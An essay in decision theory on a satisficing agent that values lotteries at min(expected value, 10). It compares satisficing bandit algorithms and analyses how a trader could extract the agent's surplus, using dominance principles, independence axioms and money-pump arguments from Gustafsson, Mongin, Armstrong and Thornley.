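Michel and colleagues' main algorithm, Sat-UCB, picks "an arbitrary" arm from those whose average reward so far is at least S, if there are any. The programmer chooses the tie rule. They prove that, under any such rule, the algorithm's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, provided some arm's true average reward exceeds S. This limits how far the agent falls short of S, but it doesn't protect the surplus, because regret is the same for an arm whose average reward is just above S as for one whose average is far higher.

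Their simpler algorithm, Simple-Sat, picks the arm with the highest average so far whenever that average reaches S. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a standard satisficing policy that does the same, and picks at random when no arm is good enough. If two arms were known to pay 100 and 10, both algorithms would choose the 100, although doing so would not lower their satisficing regret.

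Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, use a rule closer to keeping the current option. Their algorithm, SELECT, runs an ordinary reward-maximising learner for a while, then picks one of that learner's choices at random. It tries that arm a set number of times, then keeps it, without looking for a better one, as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays at or above S.

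SELECT's caution gives it a margin that the threshold agent lacks. After n trials, the algorithm subtracts √(4 log n / n) from the observed average before comparing it with S. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the subtracted amount is still about 0.17 after 1,000 trials, so an arm whose true average is exactly S will almost certainly fail the test. A trader would therefore have to leave SELECT with more than its target.

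Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse an algorithm called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which settles the matter differently. It gives each arm the value

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − S)

and picks the arm with the highest value. Suppose S is 0.6. An arm that has paid 0.7 on average and accounts for 80% of past trials has a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. An arm that has paid 0.9 and accounts for the other 20% has a value of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The algorithm picks the first, though it would pick the second if it had tried both equally often. So it is not indifferent above its target. It prefers a larger surplus, but gives more weight to arms it has tried more. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, use the same rule with neural networks that estimate the rewards.

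When every arm falls short of the target, the algorithm's preference for familiar arms reverses. If S were 0.95, the values of the same two arms would be −0.20 and −0.01, so the algorithm would pick the less familiar one. An arm that had been chosen on 20% of trials and paid only 0.5 would have a value of −0.09, so the algorithm would also pick it over the familiar arm that paid 0.7. The threshold agent would never make that choice, because below the threshold it always takes the option with the higher expected value.

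Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms and found that the algorithm lost less than an improved version of Sat-UCB. But they measured losses against the best arm and set the target halfway between the averages of the best and second-best arms. Only one arm could meet that target, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the algorithm handles several satisfactory arms.

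The formula does determine how the agent would respond to the trader. Let S be 10, and treat the agent's 100 as an arm that it has always chosen. Its value is 1 × 90 = 90. An offer of 50 that the agent has never tried has a value of 0, and so does an offer of exactly 10, however often the agent has tried it. The agent refuses both. It would settle for 50 only if it had received 50 often enough in the past. If 50 accounts for a share s of past trials and 100 for the rest, the agent picks 50 when 40s is greater than 90(1 − s), which requires s to be above about 69%. Each further choice of 50 then raises s, so the agent keeps choosing it and forgoes 50 each time, out of habit rather than indifference.

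## Extracting surplus from lotteries: which outcomes get worse

When the agent held a sure 100, swapping it for another sure amount it was indifferent to could not leave it with less than 10. Lotteries weaken that protection because the agent checks only that the average is at least 10. Suppose the agent accepts any offer it is indifferent to and holds a coin toss that yields 100 or 8. The toss is worth 54 on average, a surplus of 44.

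### Taking 44 with and without harm

The trader could collect 88 if the coin lands heads and nothing on tails, leaving the agent with 12/8, or collect 80 on heads and 8 on tails, leaving the agent with 20/0. Either way, the trader gains 44 on average and the agent's new lottery has an expected value of exactly 10. Before the toss, the agent is therefore indifferent between 100/8, 12/8 and 20/0.

On heads, the agent gets 12 from 12/8 or 20 from 20/0, where 100/8 would have given it 100, and it ranks those three sure amounts equally. On tails, 12/8 gives it 8, the same as 100/8, while 20/0 gives it nothing, and it strictly prefers 8 to 0. So by the agent's own ranking of sure amounts, 12/8 never leaves it worse off than 100/8 would have, but 20/0 leaves it worse off on tails.

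An extraction is harmful in this sense if it makes at least one outcome worse by the agent's ranking of sure amounts, and harmless otherwise.

| Offered in place of 100/8 | Expected value | Does the agent accept? | On heads | On tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/8 | 10 | yes | no worse | no worse |
| 20/0 | 10 | yes | no worse | worse |
| 56/−36 | 10 | yes | no worse | worse |
| 10/8 | 9 | no | no worse | no worse |

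A flat fee of 44, charged whichever way the coin lands, leaves the agent with the lottery 56/−36. This is probably the simplest way to charge, and it puts the agent 36 in debt half the time.

The trader never has to harm the agent to get the whole surplus. If the trader gradually lowers every outcome above 10 toward 10 and leaves the others alone, the agent's average starts above 10 and would end at 10 or below. At some point it equals 10 exactly, and the trader can stop there. In the 100/8 lottery, this happens when heads pays 12. Harmful extraction therefore earns the trader nothing extra on average, but it can make the trader's income steadier. A flat fee brings in 44 for certain, while the harmless deal brings in either 88 or nothing, so a trader who dislikes risk has a reason to choose the harmful flat fee.

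The formula doesn't limit how bad a single outcome can get. The agent would accept 100/−80, or 1,000/−980 if the trader put up the extra money for heads. The agent can be at risk even without a surplus, since it might swap a sure 10 for 20/0, which gains the trader nothing on average.

### Why the agent refuses 10/8

The agent refuses to swap 100/8 for 10/8 because the average would fall to 9, and it strictly prefers 100/8. The refusal looks odd next to the swaps above, since no outcome would get worse. The agent is indifferent between 10 and 100, and tails gives 8 in both lotteries.

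Before the toss, the agent values some of the money above 10 on heads. Tails pays 8, which is 2 below the threshold, and because the coin is fair, an extra 2 on heads makes up for it. The agent values a lottery that pays 11 on heads and 8 on tails at 9.5, and one that pays 12 on heads and 8 on tails at 10. Raising the heads payout above 12 adds nothing. So when heads pays 100, the agent values 2 of the 90 above the threshold and is indifferent to the other 88.

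How much of the payoff on heads the agent values depends on the rest of the lottery. If tails paid 10, it would be indifferent between 10 and 100 on heads. If tails paid nothing, it would need 20 on heads to reach its threshold. And if tails paid 8 but heads had only a 10% chance, it would need 28 on heads, because 0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice rules this pattern out. Savage takes as one axiom that if two options differ only on heads, their ranking should not depend on what they both pay on tails. He takes as another that preferences between sure outcomes should carry over to each event that has some chance of happening. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) isolate a weaker condition that follows from either axiom alone. Under this condition, whether one fixed amount on heads is at least as good as another should not depend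 on what tails pays. The threshold agent violates even this, since 10 on heads is as good as 100 when tails pays 10 but not when tails pays 8.

### Dominance principles

Savage motivated both axioms with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Dominance principles make this kind of reasoning precise by specifying how an agent should rank lotteries, given how it ranks their outcomes.

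Statewise dominance, as Baccelli and Hartmann formulate it, has two parts. Let L and M be lotteries that depend on the same chance event.

- If the outcome of L is at least as preferred as the outcome of M in every case, then L is at least as preferred as M.
- If, in addition, the outcome of L is strictly preferred in some case with a chance of happening, then L is strictly preferred to M.

The agent violates both parts. The first part implies that it should like 10/8 at least as much as 100/8, but it strictly prefers 100/8. The second implies that it should strictly prefer 100/8 to 20/0, but it is indifferent. Only the second violation exposes it to harmful extraction. The first violation makes it demand 2 more on heads than its ranking of sure amounts would justify.

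The dominance principle that Gustafsson used in 2010, which Mongin quotes in full, is close to the second part but also requires the states to be independent of the lotteries. This excludes cases where preferring a lottery changes the chances of the states. A fair coin meets this requirement, so the agent's indifference between 100/8 and 20/0 violates Gustafsson's principle too.

Mongin calls this strong dominance and contrasts it with weak dominance, which applies only when one lottery has the strictly preferred outcome in every state. Mongin writes that strong dominance is fairly widely accepted, but only weak dominance is "universally endorsed".

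The threshold agent always obeys weak dominance, meaning that it prefers L to M if it strictly prefers L's outcome to M's in every state. In that case, every outcome of M must be below 10, because the agent has no strict preferences among amounts of 10 or more, and L must pay more than M in every state. E(M) is therefore below 10 and E(L) is above E(M), so V(L) is greater than V(M). For example, the agent prefers 8/4 to 7/3. No trader can persuade it to accept a swap that it considers worse on both heads and tails. To make 100/8 worse on both sides, a trader would have to leave less than 10 on heads and less than 8 on tails. The average would then be below 9, so the agent would refuse.

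Mongin also states an indifference principle, under which an agent is indifferent between two bets if it is indifferent between their outcomes in every event. The agent violates this principle when it prefers 12/8 to 10/8.

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries by the probabilities of their outcomes, regardless of which side of the coin produces which outcome. In the version in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025), an agent should prefer L to M if, for every possible outcome of either lottery, L is at least as likely as M to produce something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome L is more likely to do so.

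Suppose the trader offers 0/20 for 100/8. Neither lottery statewise dominates the other, because the agent considers 0/20 worse on heads but better on tails. Both lotteries have a 50% chance of paying 10 or more, but 100/8 is certain to pay at least 8, while 0/20 has only a 50% chance of doing so. The agent is indifferent between them, so it violates stochastic dominance. A trader could disguise a harmful swap by switching which side of the coin pays which amount, and anyone checking only for statewise dominance would miss it.

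In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses the narrower principle that if an agent prefers a prize to a soured version of it, then replacing the prize with the soured version in a lottery should make the lottery worse. Replacing the 8 in 100/8 with 0 leaves 100/0, which has an expected value of 50, so the agent doesn't mind. Gustafsson argues that even risk-averse people should accept this principle, because the soured lottery is at least as likely to give an outcome they don't want. So neither caution nor a taste for gambling explains the agent's indifference.

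Baccelli and Hartmann also discuss obvious dominance, a much weaker requirement introduced by the economist Shengwu Li in 2017. It requires that L be at least as preferred as M whenever the worst outcome of L is at least as preferred as the best outcome of M. The threshold agent obeys this. But Baccelli and Hartmann add a strict part, which requires that L be strictly preferred if its outcome is also strictly better in some case that could happen. A sure 10 meets this condition against 20/0, since 10 ties with 20 and beats 0, but the agent is still indifferent between them.

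All these tests use the agent's own ranking of outcomes. If outcomes were compared in money instead, 100/8 would also dominate 12/8, and a sure 100 would dominate a sure 10. But that comparison assumes the agent ought to care about sure amounts above 10, which is the point in dispute.

### How Gustafsson turns ties into a cycle

Gustafsson's purpose in 2010 was to exploit people with intransitive ties without relying on small bonuses or charges. Take the coffee drinker again, who can taste only the difference between one lump of sugar and three, and prefers three. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and three tickets pay out cups of coffee with these numbers of lumps:

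| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ticket Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ticket Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The drinker can't taste the difference between Y and X on red or blue, and prefers Y on green, so strong dominance requires them to prefer Y to X. For similar reasons they must prefer Z to Y and X to Z. These preferences form a cycle, and the dean can charge the drinker for going round it.

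Mongin accepts the principle but finds two limits on its use. First, the cycle arises only if the drinker believes that each of the three colours has some chance. If they are sure that the wheel will never stop on green, they no longer have a reason to prefer Y to X. Second, preferences may depend on the event. Mongin imagines a climber choosing between three mountains without knowing how fit they will be next year. They will find all three climbs equally dull if they are very fit and equally horrible if they are unfit. They would prefer the highest to the lowest only if they were moderately fit, and even then they couldn't tell either from the one in between. If the bets depend on the climber's fitness, strong dominance gives a strict preference in only one of the three comparisons, which isn't enough for a cycle.

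The threshold agent treats heads and tails alike, so its preferences don't depend on the event in this way. How much it values extra money on heads depends on how much tails pays. Gustafsson's tickets can't be used to exploit it as it stands, because its ranking is transitive and it doesn't obey strong dominance.

But if someone tried to protect the agent by adding statewise dominance as a tie-breaker, the tickets could be used to exploit it. The agent would then prefer 100/8 to 20/0. It would still be indifferent between 20/0 and 0/20, and between 0/20 and 100/8, because neither lottery in those pairs dominates the other. These preferences follow the same pattern as the coffee drinker's. If the agent also followed strong dominance when choosing between tickets with these three lotteries as prizes, its preferences would be cyclic, and the dean could take its money after all.

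### Whether only the whole lottery matters

A defender of the agent can reply that these tests are misdirected, because the agent ranks whole lotteries. A sure 8 and a sure 0 are two particular lotteries, and the agent prefers the first, but neither is on offer before the toss. The agent is choosing between 100/8 and 20/0, which both reach the threshold. By the same rule, it refuses 10/8 because that lottery falls below the threshold, so its choices are at least consistent.

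This reply is most convincing when the agent faces many similar tosses. A single toss of 20/0 pays either 20 or nothing, but over 10,000 independent tosses the average payment has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it will almost certainly be between 9.7 and 10.3. An agent that cares about its average payment would then get very nearly the amount the formula gives.

Francis and Gustafsson discuss a principle that counts against the reply. They call it the primacy of final outcomes, and it says that expectations matter only because they help us get outcomes we prefer. They take this to mean that anything that favours one gamble over another must come from something that favours its final outcomes. The 8 on tails favours 100/8 over 20/0, and nothing in the agent's own ranking favours 20/0, so its indifference between the two gambles is hard to explain. Its preference for 100/8 over 10/8 is just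 as puzzling, since they differ only in giving 100 or 10 on heads.

If the extra 90 were a reason to prefer 100/8 to 10/8, it should also be a reason to prefer a sure 100 to a sure 10, but the agent ranks the two sure amounts equally. The defender might reply that the extra 90 does favour the 100 without settling the comparison. Francis and Gustafsson allow for such considerations. For example, someone choosing between law and poetry may have no overall preference, because law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. But nothing counts against the extra 90, so if it favoured the sure 100, the agent should prefer the sure 100 to the sure 10.

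The defender could also count the lottery as part of the outcome, so that getting 0 after holding a lottery worth 10 is different from simply getting 0. Gustafsson objects that unlimited redescription would excuse any series of choices, and argues that we should distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. The threshold agent doesn't care about this difference in any case. If tails came up and someone offered it 8 instead of 0, it would take the 8, whatever lottery it had held.

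So I think the defender has to reject strong dominance outright. Mongin mentions objections to it from game theory, where players who apply it repeatedly sometimes rule out very natural equilibria. But a coin toss involves no other player whose choices the agent has to predict. The defender would need to argue that a rational agent can prefer 8 to 0 and still be indifferent to losing 8 on tails when it gains nothing it values on heads. Accepting 12/8 in place of 100/8 needs no such argument, because the agent ranks their outcomes equally whichever way the coin lands.

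## Offers before and after a chance event

A trader who gives the agent 12/8 in place of 100/8 makes only one offer, before the toss. By making another offer after the toss, the trader can take more and push the agent's average below 10. This works because the agent values some of the money above 10 on heads before the toss, but no longer minds losing that money once the coin has landed heads.

### Three versions of independence

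The relevant axiom is independence. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) introduces it with a coin toss that decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. If travel money is added to the Freedonia trip and nothing else changes, anyone who wants the money should prefer the new arrangement. Gustafsson then distinguishes several versions of the axiom. Each compares two lotteries, X and Y, before and after both are mixed with a third lottery, Z, in the same proportion, for example by tossing a coin that gives Z on heads and the original lottery on tails.

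- Weak independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it does not prefer the mixture with Y to the mixture with X.
- Strong independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with Y.
- Biconditional independence: the agent ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if it ranks the mixture with X at least as high as the mixture with Y.

(Gustafsson's full names for these are the weak strict-preference, strong strict-preference and biconditional weak-preference versions.)

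The threshold agent satisfies weak independence. If it prefers X to Y, then E(X) is greater than E(Y). When each is mixed with the same probability of Z, the mixture containing X still has the higher expected value, so the cap may make the agent indifferent between the mixtures but cannot reverse its preference.

The agent's preferences violate strong independence. It prefers a sure 8 to a sure 5, but if it gets 100 when a fair coin lands heads, it is indifferent between getting 8 and getting 5 on tails, because both averages (54 and 52.5) are above its threshold.

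The agent's preferences also violate biconditional independence. The agent is indifferent between a sure 100 and a sure 10, but it prefers an even chance of 100 or 0, which averages 50, to an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. Mixing both options with the same third outcome can therefore create a preference by lowering one option below the threshold, or remove a preference by raising both above it.

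Gustafsson invented a theory with a similar pattern to show that weak independence is not enough for expected utility theory. In this theory, outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery with a probability G of a good outcome and C of a cancelling one scores

max{G − C, 0}.

Gustafsson uses a theory that puts a floor under a lottery's score, but only as a counterexample, and calls it implausible. Under this theory, a good outcome is better than a neutral one. But if a fair coin gives one of these outcomes on heads, and an outcome that would cancel the good one on tails, the lottery scores 0 whether heads gives the good outcome or the neutral one. The threshold agent differs in having a ceiling rather than a floor.

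The threshold agent would serve equally well. Its ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies the continuity axiom, under which, if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The agent satisfies this axiom because a small change in the probabilities changes E(L) only slightly. It therefore meets every standard axiom of expected utility theory except strong independence.

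Most disputes about independence concern a different violation. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. The online post *On The Independence Axiom* defends these preferences on the grounds that a person faces the whole lottery at once, so what they want from one part can reasonably depend on the rest.

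The threshold agent's preferences about what it gets on heads also depend on what tails pays, but it never has the Allais preferences. In both pairs, the option with a chance of $5 million has the higher average payoff, so the agent either prefers it or is indifferent. Arguments for the Allais preferences therefore don't support this agent's preferences, and Gustafsson's money pump against the Allais preferences doesn't work on it.

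### Where Gustafsson's forcing pump stops

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson gives a forcing money pump against people who violate weak independence. One example is someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

Suppose this person holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million, which comes in two stages. They have a two-in-three chance of getting through a draw, and if they do, they toss a coin for the $3 million. Before the draw, a trader asks for a small fee to go away. If they refuse and get through the draw, the trader will offer them a sure $1 million in place of the toss, and they know they will accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They would rather pay the fee and keep their one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they pay. They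 could have kept that chance without paying by refusing both offers.

This pump works only if a strict preference reverses, and the threshold agent's strict preferences never do. To cover agents who violate only the stronger versions, Gustafsson adds premises about rational preference and derives a reversal from them. The threshold agent prefers 8 to 5 but is indifferent between 100/8 and 100/5, which under these premises would lead to a reversal as follows.

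1. The agent prefers 8 to 5 by some margin, so it also prefers 7 to 5.
2. The agent prefers 8 to 7, so it should prefer 100/8 to 100/7.
3. The agent is indifferent between 100/5 and 100/8, so by transitivity it should prefer 100/5 to 100/7.

The agent would then prefer 7 to 5 but 100/5 to 100/7, so the pump could start. The derivation fails at step 2, which relies on Gustafsson's principle of stochastic dominance. The averages of 100/8 and 100/7 are 54 and 53.5, so the agent is indifferent between them.

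The other derivation starts from the agent's indifference between 100 and 10 and its preference for 100/0 over 10/0.

1. Some charge should make 100/0 worse but leave it better than 10/0. A flat charge of 42 does this, because 58/−42 averages 8.
2. Since 58 is a soured version of 100, the agent should prefer 100 to 58.
3. The agent is indifferent between 10 and 100, so by transitivity it should prefer 10 to 58.
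4. The agent prefers 58/0 to 58/−42, and 58/−42 to 10/0, so it prefers 58/0 to 10/0.

Steps 3 and 4 together would be a reversal. This time the agent accepts step 4, which uses stochastic dominance, but does not accept step 2, which relies on the Souring Principle. It is indifferent between 100 and 58.

A different charge wouldn't help. In the 2020 version of the argument, Gustafsson requires every outcome of the soured lottery to be less preferred than the outcome it replaces. The agent would mind the charge on heads only if it left less than 10 there, and the charge on tails must leave less than 0. Any such lottery averages less than 5, so it is worse than 10/0. The derivation then fails at step 1, which requires the soured lottery to be better than 10/0.

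### Why trades the agent strictly prefers cannot drain it

If no trader can force a reversal on the agent, the remaining danger is a long series of trades separated by coin tosses. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls an approach to such a series myopic if it treats each choice as the only one the agent will ever face. A short proof shows that a myopic threshold agent that cares only about money can lose on average only through ties.

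Let m be the expected value of the agent's holding, given what it knows so far. Only two kinds of event change m.

- A coin lands. This may move m up or down, but the average of the possible new values equals the old one. When the agent holds 10/4, m is 7, and the toss changes it to 10 or 4, which average 7.
- The agent makes a trade. If it strictly prefers the new holding, m rises, because this agent strictly prefers only holdings with a higher expected value.

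So if the agent makes only trades that it strictly prefers, the expected value of m never falls, and it rises with every trade that has some chance of taking place. This holds for any number of tosses and trades, even if the trader adapts each offer to the results so far.

The agent strictly prefers 21/0 to a sure 8, so it will accept that swap and could still end up with nothing through bad luck. But the trader loses an average of 2.50 on the swap, so this is a poor way to extract surplus.

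The proof assumes that the trader knows no more about the coin than the agent does. A trader who knew that the coin would land tails could profit from the same swap every time. Gustafsson excludes such cases from money-pump arguments because losing to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show irrationality.

In a tie, however, the agent may accept an offer that lowers m from above 10 to 10. Below the threshold, two holdings tie only if their expected values are equal, so a tied trade leaves m unchanged. The agent's average loss therefore can't exceed the surplus it gives up in ties, with each amount weighted by the probability that the agent reaches that trade.

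Armstrong's *Money pumping* reaches the same conclusion by classifying pumps as strong or weak. In a strong pump, both parties return to exactly where they started, and no lottery comes due before they do, so the trader can repeat it immediately. A weak pump leaves the victim where they would have been without trading, apart from the trader's fee, but lotteries may have come due in the meantime. Armstrong shows that, for agents whose preferences are complete, continuous and consistent, transitivity rules out strong pumps and independence rules out weak ones.

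The threshold agent is transitive, so no strong pump works on it. According to Armstrong, a strict weak pump, one with no tied trades, works only on an agent that can prefer one lottery before the coin toss but prefer the other lottery's result whichever way the coin lands. The threshold agent can't do this, because a lottery with a higher expected value on both heads and tails has a higher expected value overall. That leaves weak pumps with at least one tied trade.

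### A weak pump that works

Suppose the agent holds a gamble that pays 10 on heads and 4 on tails (10/4), which averages 7, and accepts any offer it is indifferent to. The trader offers an extra 90 on heads for a fee of 4, payable whichever way the coin lands. This would give the agent 96/0, which averages 48, so it strictly prefers to pay. If the coin lands heads, the trader then offers to exchange the 96 for 10. The agent is indifferent between the two amounts, so it accepts.

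| Stage | What the agent gets on heads/tails | Average, seen from before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | 10/4 | 7 |
| after paying 4 for an extra 90 on heads | 96/0 | 48 |
| after the swap that follows heads | 10/0 | 5 |

On heads, the agent ends up with the 10 it would have had anyway. On tails, it has nothing instead of 4. The trader breaks even on heads, because it immediately gets back the 90 it promised, and gains 4 on tails.

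The first trade raised the agent's average by 41, as the proof requires. The tied trade lost 86 half the time, or 43 on average, so the agent ended up 2 worse off on average than when it began.

Armstrong's proof in *Money pumping* shows that if an agent satisfies independence and prefers a new lottery to its old one, at least one result of the coin toss must leave it with something it prefers. The threshold agent violates independence. It strictly prefers 96/0 to 10/4 and pays to switch, even though heads gives it 96 instead of 10, which it considers no better, and tails gives it 0 instead of 4, which it considers worse.

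The trader can also raise the fee. The agent agrees as long as the extra money on heads is more than twice the fee, since it gets the extra money only half the time. It would pay 1,000 for an extra 2,100 on heads, leaving it with 1,110 after heads and a debt of 996 after tails, an average of 57. After heads, it would swap the 1,110 for 10. The trader can therefore promise any amount on heads at no cost, as long as the agent is sure to accept the swap.

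Large promises are risky if the agent might refuse the swap. An agent that keeps what it has when indifferent would keep the 96, and the trader would lose 86 on heads. The trader could reduce this loss by promising only 9. The agent would still pay 4, because 15 on heads and 0 on tails averages 7.50. If it then refused to swap 15 for 10, the trader would lose only 5.

A trinket removes this risk if the agent uses trinkets to break ties. After heads, the trader offers 10 and a trinket for the 96, and the agent strictly prefers the offer. It has strictly preferred both trades but ends up with 10 and a trinket on heads and nothing on tails. Before the toss, it would have ranked this outcome below its original 10/4, because the average is 5 rather than 7 and the agent counts trinkets only in a tie. The proof about strict trades does not apply to this agent, because it will strictly prefer to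 give up money for a trinket. A trader with a second good to offer can therefore compel a myopic agent to give up more than its surplus.

### Repeating double or nothing

An agent that starts with a sure 10 has no surplus, and swaps between sure amounts can't leave it with less, but adding a coin toss can. Suppose again that the agent accepts every tied offer. The trader offers double or nothing on the 10. The agent is indifferent, because 20/0 averages 10, so it accepts. If it loses, it has nothing. If it wins, it has 20, and the trader asks for 10 back. The agent is indifferent again and agrees.

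One round turns a sure 10 into 10/0, which averages 5. If the agent still has its 10, the trader can repeat the offer. After k rounds, the agent has 10 only if it has won every toss, which has a probability of 1/2ᵏ, so its expected holding, seen from the start, is

10/2ᵏ.

| Rounds | Chance that the agent still has 10 | Expected holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 10 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.50 |
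| 5 | 1/32 | about 0.31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 0.01 |

The agent never accepts an offer that would leave its expected value below 10 at the time. The bet is fair, and giving back 10 when asked leaves the agent with exactly 10. But the bet was fair only because heads paid 20, and the agent gives back half of that as soon as it arrives. The threshold therefore limits the loss from each trade but not the total loss from the series.

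The trader could reduce the agent's expected holding as much with a single ticket as with ten rounds of double or nothing. A ticket with a 1-in-1,024 chance of 10,240 also averages 10, so the agent would accept it in place of its sure 10. If the ticket won, the agent would then hand back all but 10.

The agent can still lose money once it has nothing. Below the threshold of 10, it strictly prefers any bet that raises its average, and it includes winnings above 10 in that average. Suppose it holds 0 and the trader offers a fair coin flip that wins it 31 on heads and loses it 30 on tails. The average is 0.50, so the agent must accept. On heads it will give up 21 and keep 10, and on tails it will owe 30, so its average is now −10. The trader can continue for as long as someone will lend the agent money.

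These schemes depend to different degrees on the tie rule. Starting from a sure 10, double or nothing works only if the agent accepts two offers per round that leave it indifferent. An agent that keeps what it has when indifferent would refuse the first bet, while one that tosses a coin would eventually accept both offers if the trader kept making them. Starting from 0, the agent's preferences require it to take the bet, so the trader relies on the tie rule only to recover the winnings.

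### Paying to avoid one's own later indifference

A myopic agent falls for these schemes because it doesn't consider what it will do after the toss. Suppose the agent knows the trader's whole plan and its own tie rule, and works backwards from the last offer. When it holds 10/4, it sees that 96/0 would become 10/0, which averages 5, so it refuses to pay the 4. When it holds a sure 10, it sees that double or nothing would also leave it with 10/0, so it refuses the bet. A closing note in *Money pumping* allows that an agent that violates independence can look ahead, compensate for what the trader will do, and behave as though it satisfied the axiom.

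An agent that can foresee its own indifference may pay to avoid the consequences. Suppose it holds a gamble on a fair coin that pays 18 on heads and 2 on tails, which averages exactly 10. A trader says that if the coin lands heads, they will offer 10 for the 18, and the agent knows that it would accept. The trader will forgo this offer if the agent pays a fee of 2 before the flip.

| What happens | What the agent gets on heads/tails | Average |
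|---|---|---|
| it refuses to pay and keeps the 18 on heads | 18/2 | 10 |
| it refuses to pay and swaps the 18 for 10 on heads | 10/2 | 6 |
| it pays 2 | 16/0 | 8 |

The agent most prefers the first of these results but does not expect to get it. It expects that refusing would lead to 10/2, and it strictly prefers 16/0, so it pays. It would have paid any fee below 4.

The agent could have kept 18/2 by turning down both offers. Instead it has 16/0, which is 2 less on either heads or tails, and it ranks 16/0 strictly below 18/2. This meets Gustafsson's definition of a money pump. The trader's scheme is the same as the one for the person with a chance of $3 million, but that person would take the sure $1 million because they prefer it, while the threshold agent would swap 18 for 10 only because of its tie rule. Rationality requires the agent to pay once it expects to swap, but nothing requires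 it to swap, so the pump is non-forcing.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally recommended this kind of foresight, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice, as a way to violate independence without being open to money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that sophisticated choosers sometimes have to settle for a plan worse than another they could have followed, which counts as being pumped on the usual definition. The post's author then added a note accepting the point. Thornley's objection also applies to the threshold agent if it expects to settle a later tie in the trader's favour, even though it never reverses a strict preference.

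The trader may prefer the fee to the swap. Waiting for heads would bring in 8 half the time, which is 4 on average, whereas a fee just under 4 brings in nearly as much for certain. But the threat is worth paying to avoid only if the agent is likely enough to give in. If it thinks it would accept the swap with probability q, refusing to pay gives it an average of

(18 − 8q + 2)/2 = 10 − 4q,

so it will strictly prefer to pay a fee only if the fee is less than 4q. An agent that expected to settle the tie with a fair coin, and to receive only one such offer, would be indifferent to paying 2. An agent that was certain to keep the 18 would pay nothing.

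## Judging whether the agent has been exploited

The agent that pays 2 for protection ends up with a gamble it ranks below its original one, while the agent that swaps 100 for 10 ranks what it gets just as high as what it gave up. Both have made a trader richer and received nothing they wanted in return. Gustafsson and Thornley each offer a test for exploitation, and they give different results in some of these cases.

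### Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability

Gustafsson's principle forbids people to pay knowingly for something they could have kept for free. Suppose someone could have kept X but follows a plan that leaves them with Y. They violate the principle if four conditions hold:

- Y is a souring of X, meaning a version that is certainly worse.
- They prefer X to Y.
- They could have kept X by walking away from all the trader's offers.
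- They knew in advance which offers they would face.

Swapping 100 for 10 does not meet the second condition, because the agent is indifferent between them. Accepting 20/0 in place of 100/8 does not meet it either, because both have a V of 10. So neither swap is objectionable under the principle, however much the trader makes.

Paying for protection meets all four conditions, since the agent ends up with 16 on heads and 0 on tails when it could have kept 18 and 2. Before the toss, the agent prefers 18 on heads to 16, even though the two might seem equally good to it, because with only 2 on tails it needs 18 on heads to average 10.

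Double or nothing is harder to classify. After one round the agent has 10/0 instead of a sure 10, and it prefers the sure 10. But 10/0 is not certainly worse, because on heads the agent still has its 10, so the first condition fails. It also fails after any number of rounds, because some sequence of tosses always leaves the agent with its 10. As long as the agent's holding averages at least 10, every toss has at least one result that keeps the average at 10 or more, and the agent then refuses any offer that would lower it below 10.

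Gustafsson's Principle of Limit Unexploitability covers losses that are almost certain. It forbids losing a fixed amount with a probability as close to 1 as the trader likes when the agent could have walked away without losing anything. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the agent has only about a 0.1% chance of keeping its 10, and the trader can make that chance as small as they like by adding rounds. An agent that knowingly goes along with this violates the limit principle. Gustafsson accepts that this principle may be less plausible than the original. In the cases it was written for, the trader has to run a tiny risk of handing over something valuable. Here the trader runs no such risk if the agent always accepts ties, because the agent returns its winnings after every toss it wins.

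### Thornley's test and what the agent cares about

By Thornley's wording, an agent can be exploited even if its loss is not certain. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If the agent follows a dominated strategy and someone else gains from its loss, that person has exploited it. Double or nothing meets this test, because the agent has less on tails and no more on heads. Paying for protection also meets it.

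Whether swapping 100 for 10 counts as exploitation depends on what "cares about" means. If the agent's preferences show everything it cares about, it does not care about the 90, and the trader has not exploited it. But the agent may care about money in general and judge that 10 is enough, just as a host might care about feeding the guests and still be indifferent between ten spare loaves and a hundred. On that reading, the agent with 10 is worse off in a respect it cares about and better off in none, so the trader has exploited it.

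The formula min(E, 10) describes how the agent ranks its options but not why, so it cannot settle this. Gustafsson's framework favours the first reading because it assumes that preferences over fully described outcomes capture everything a person cares about.

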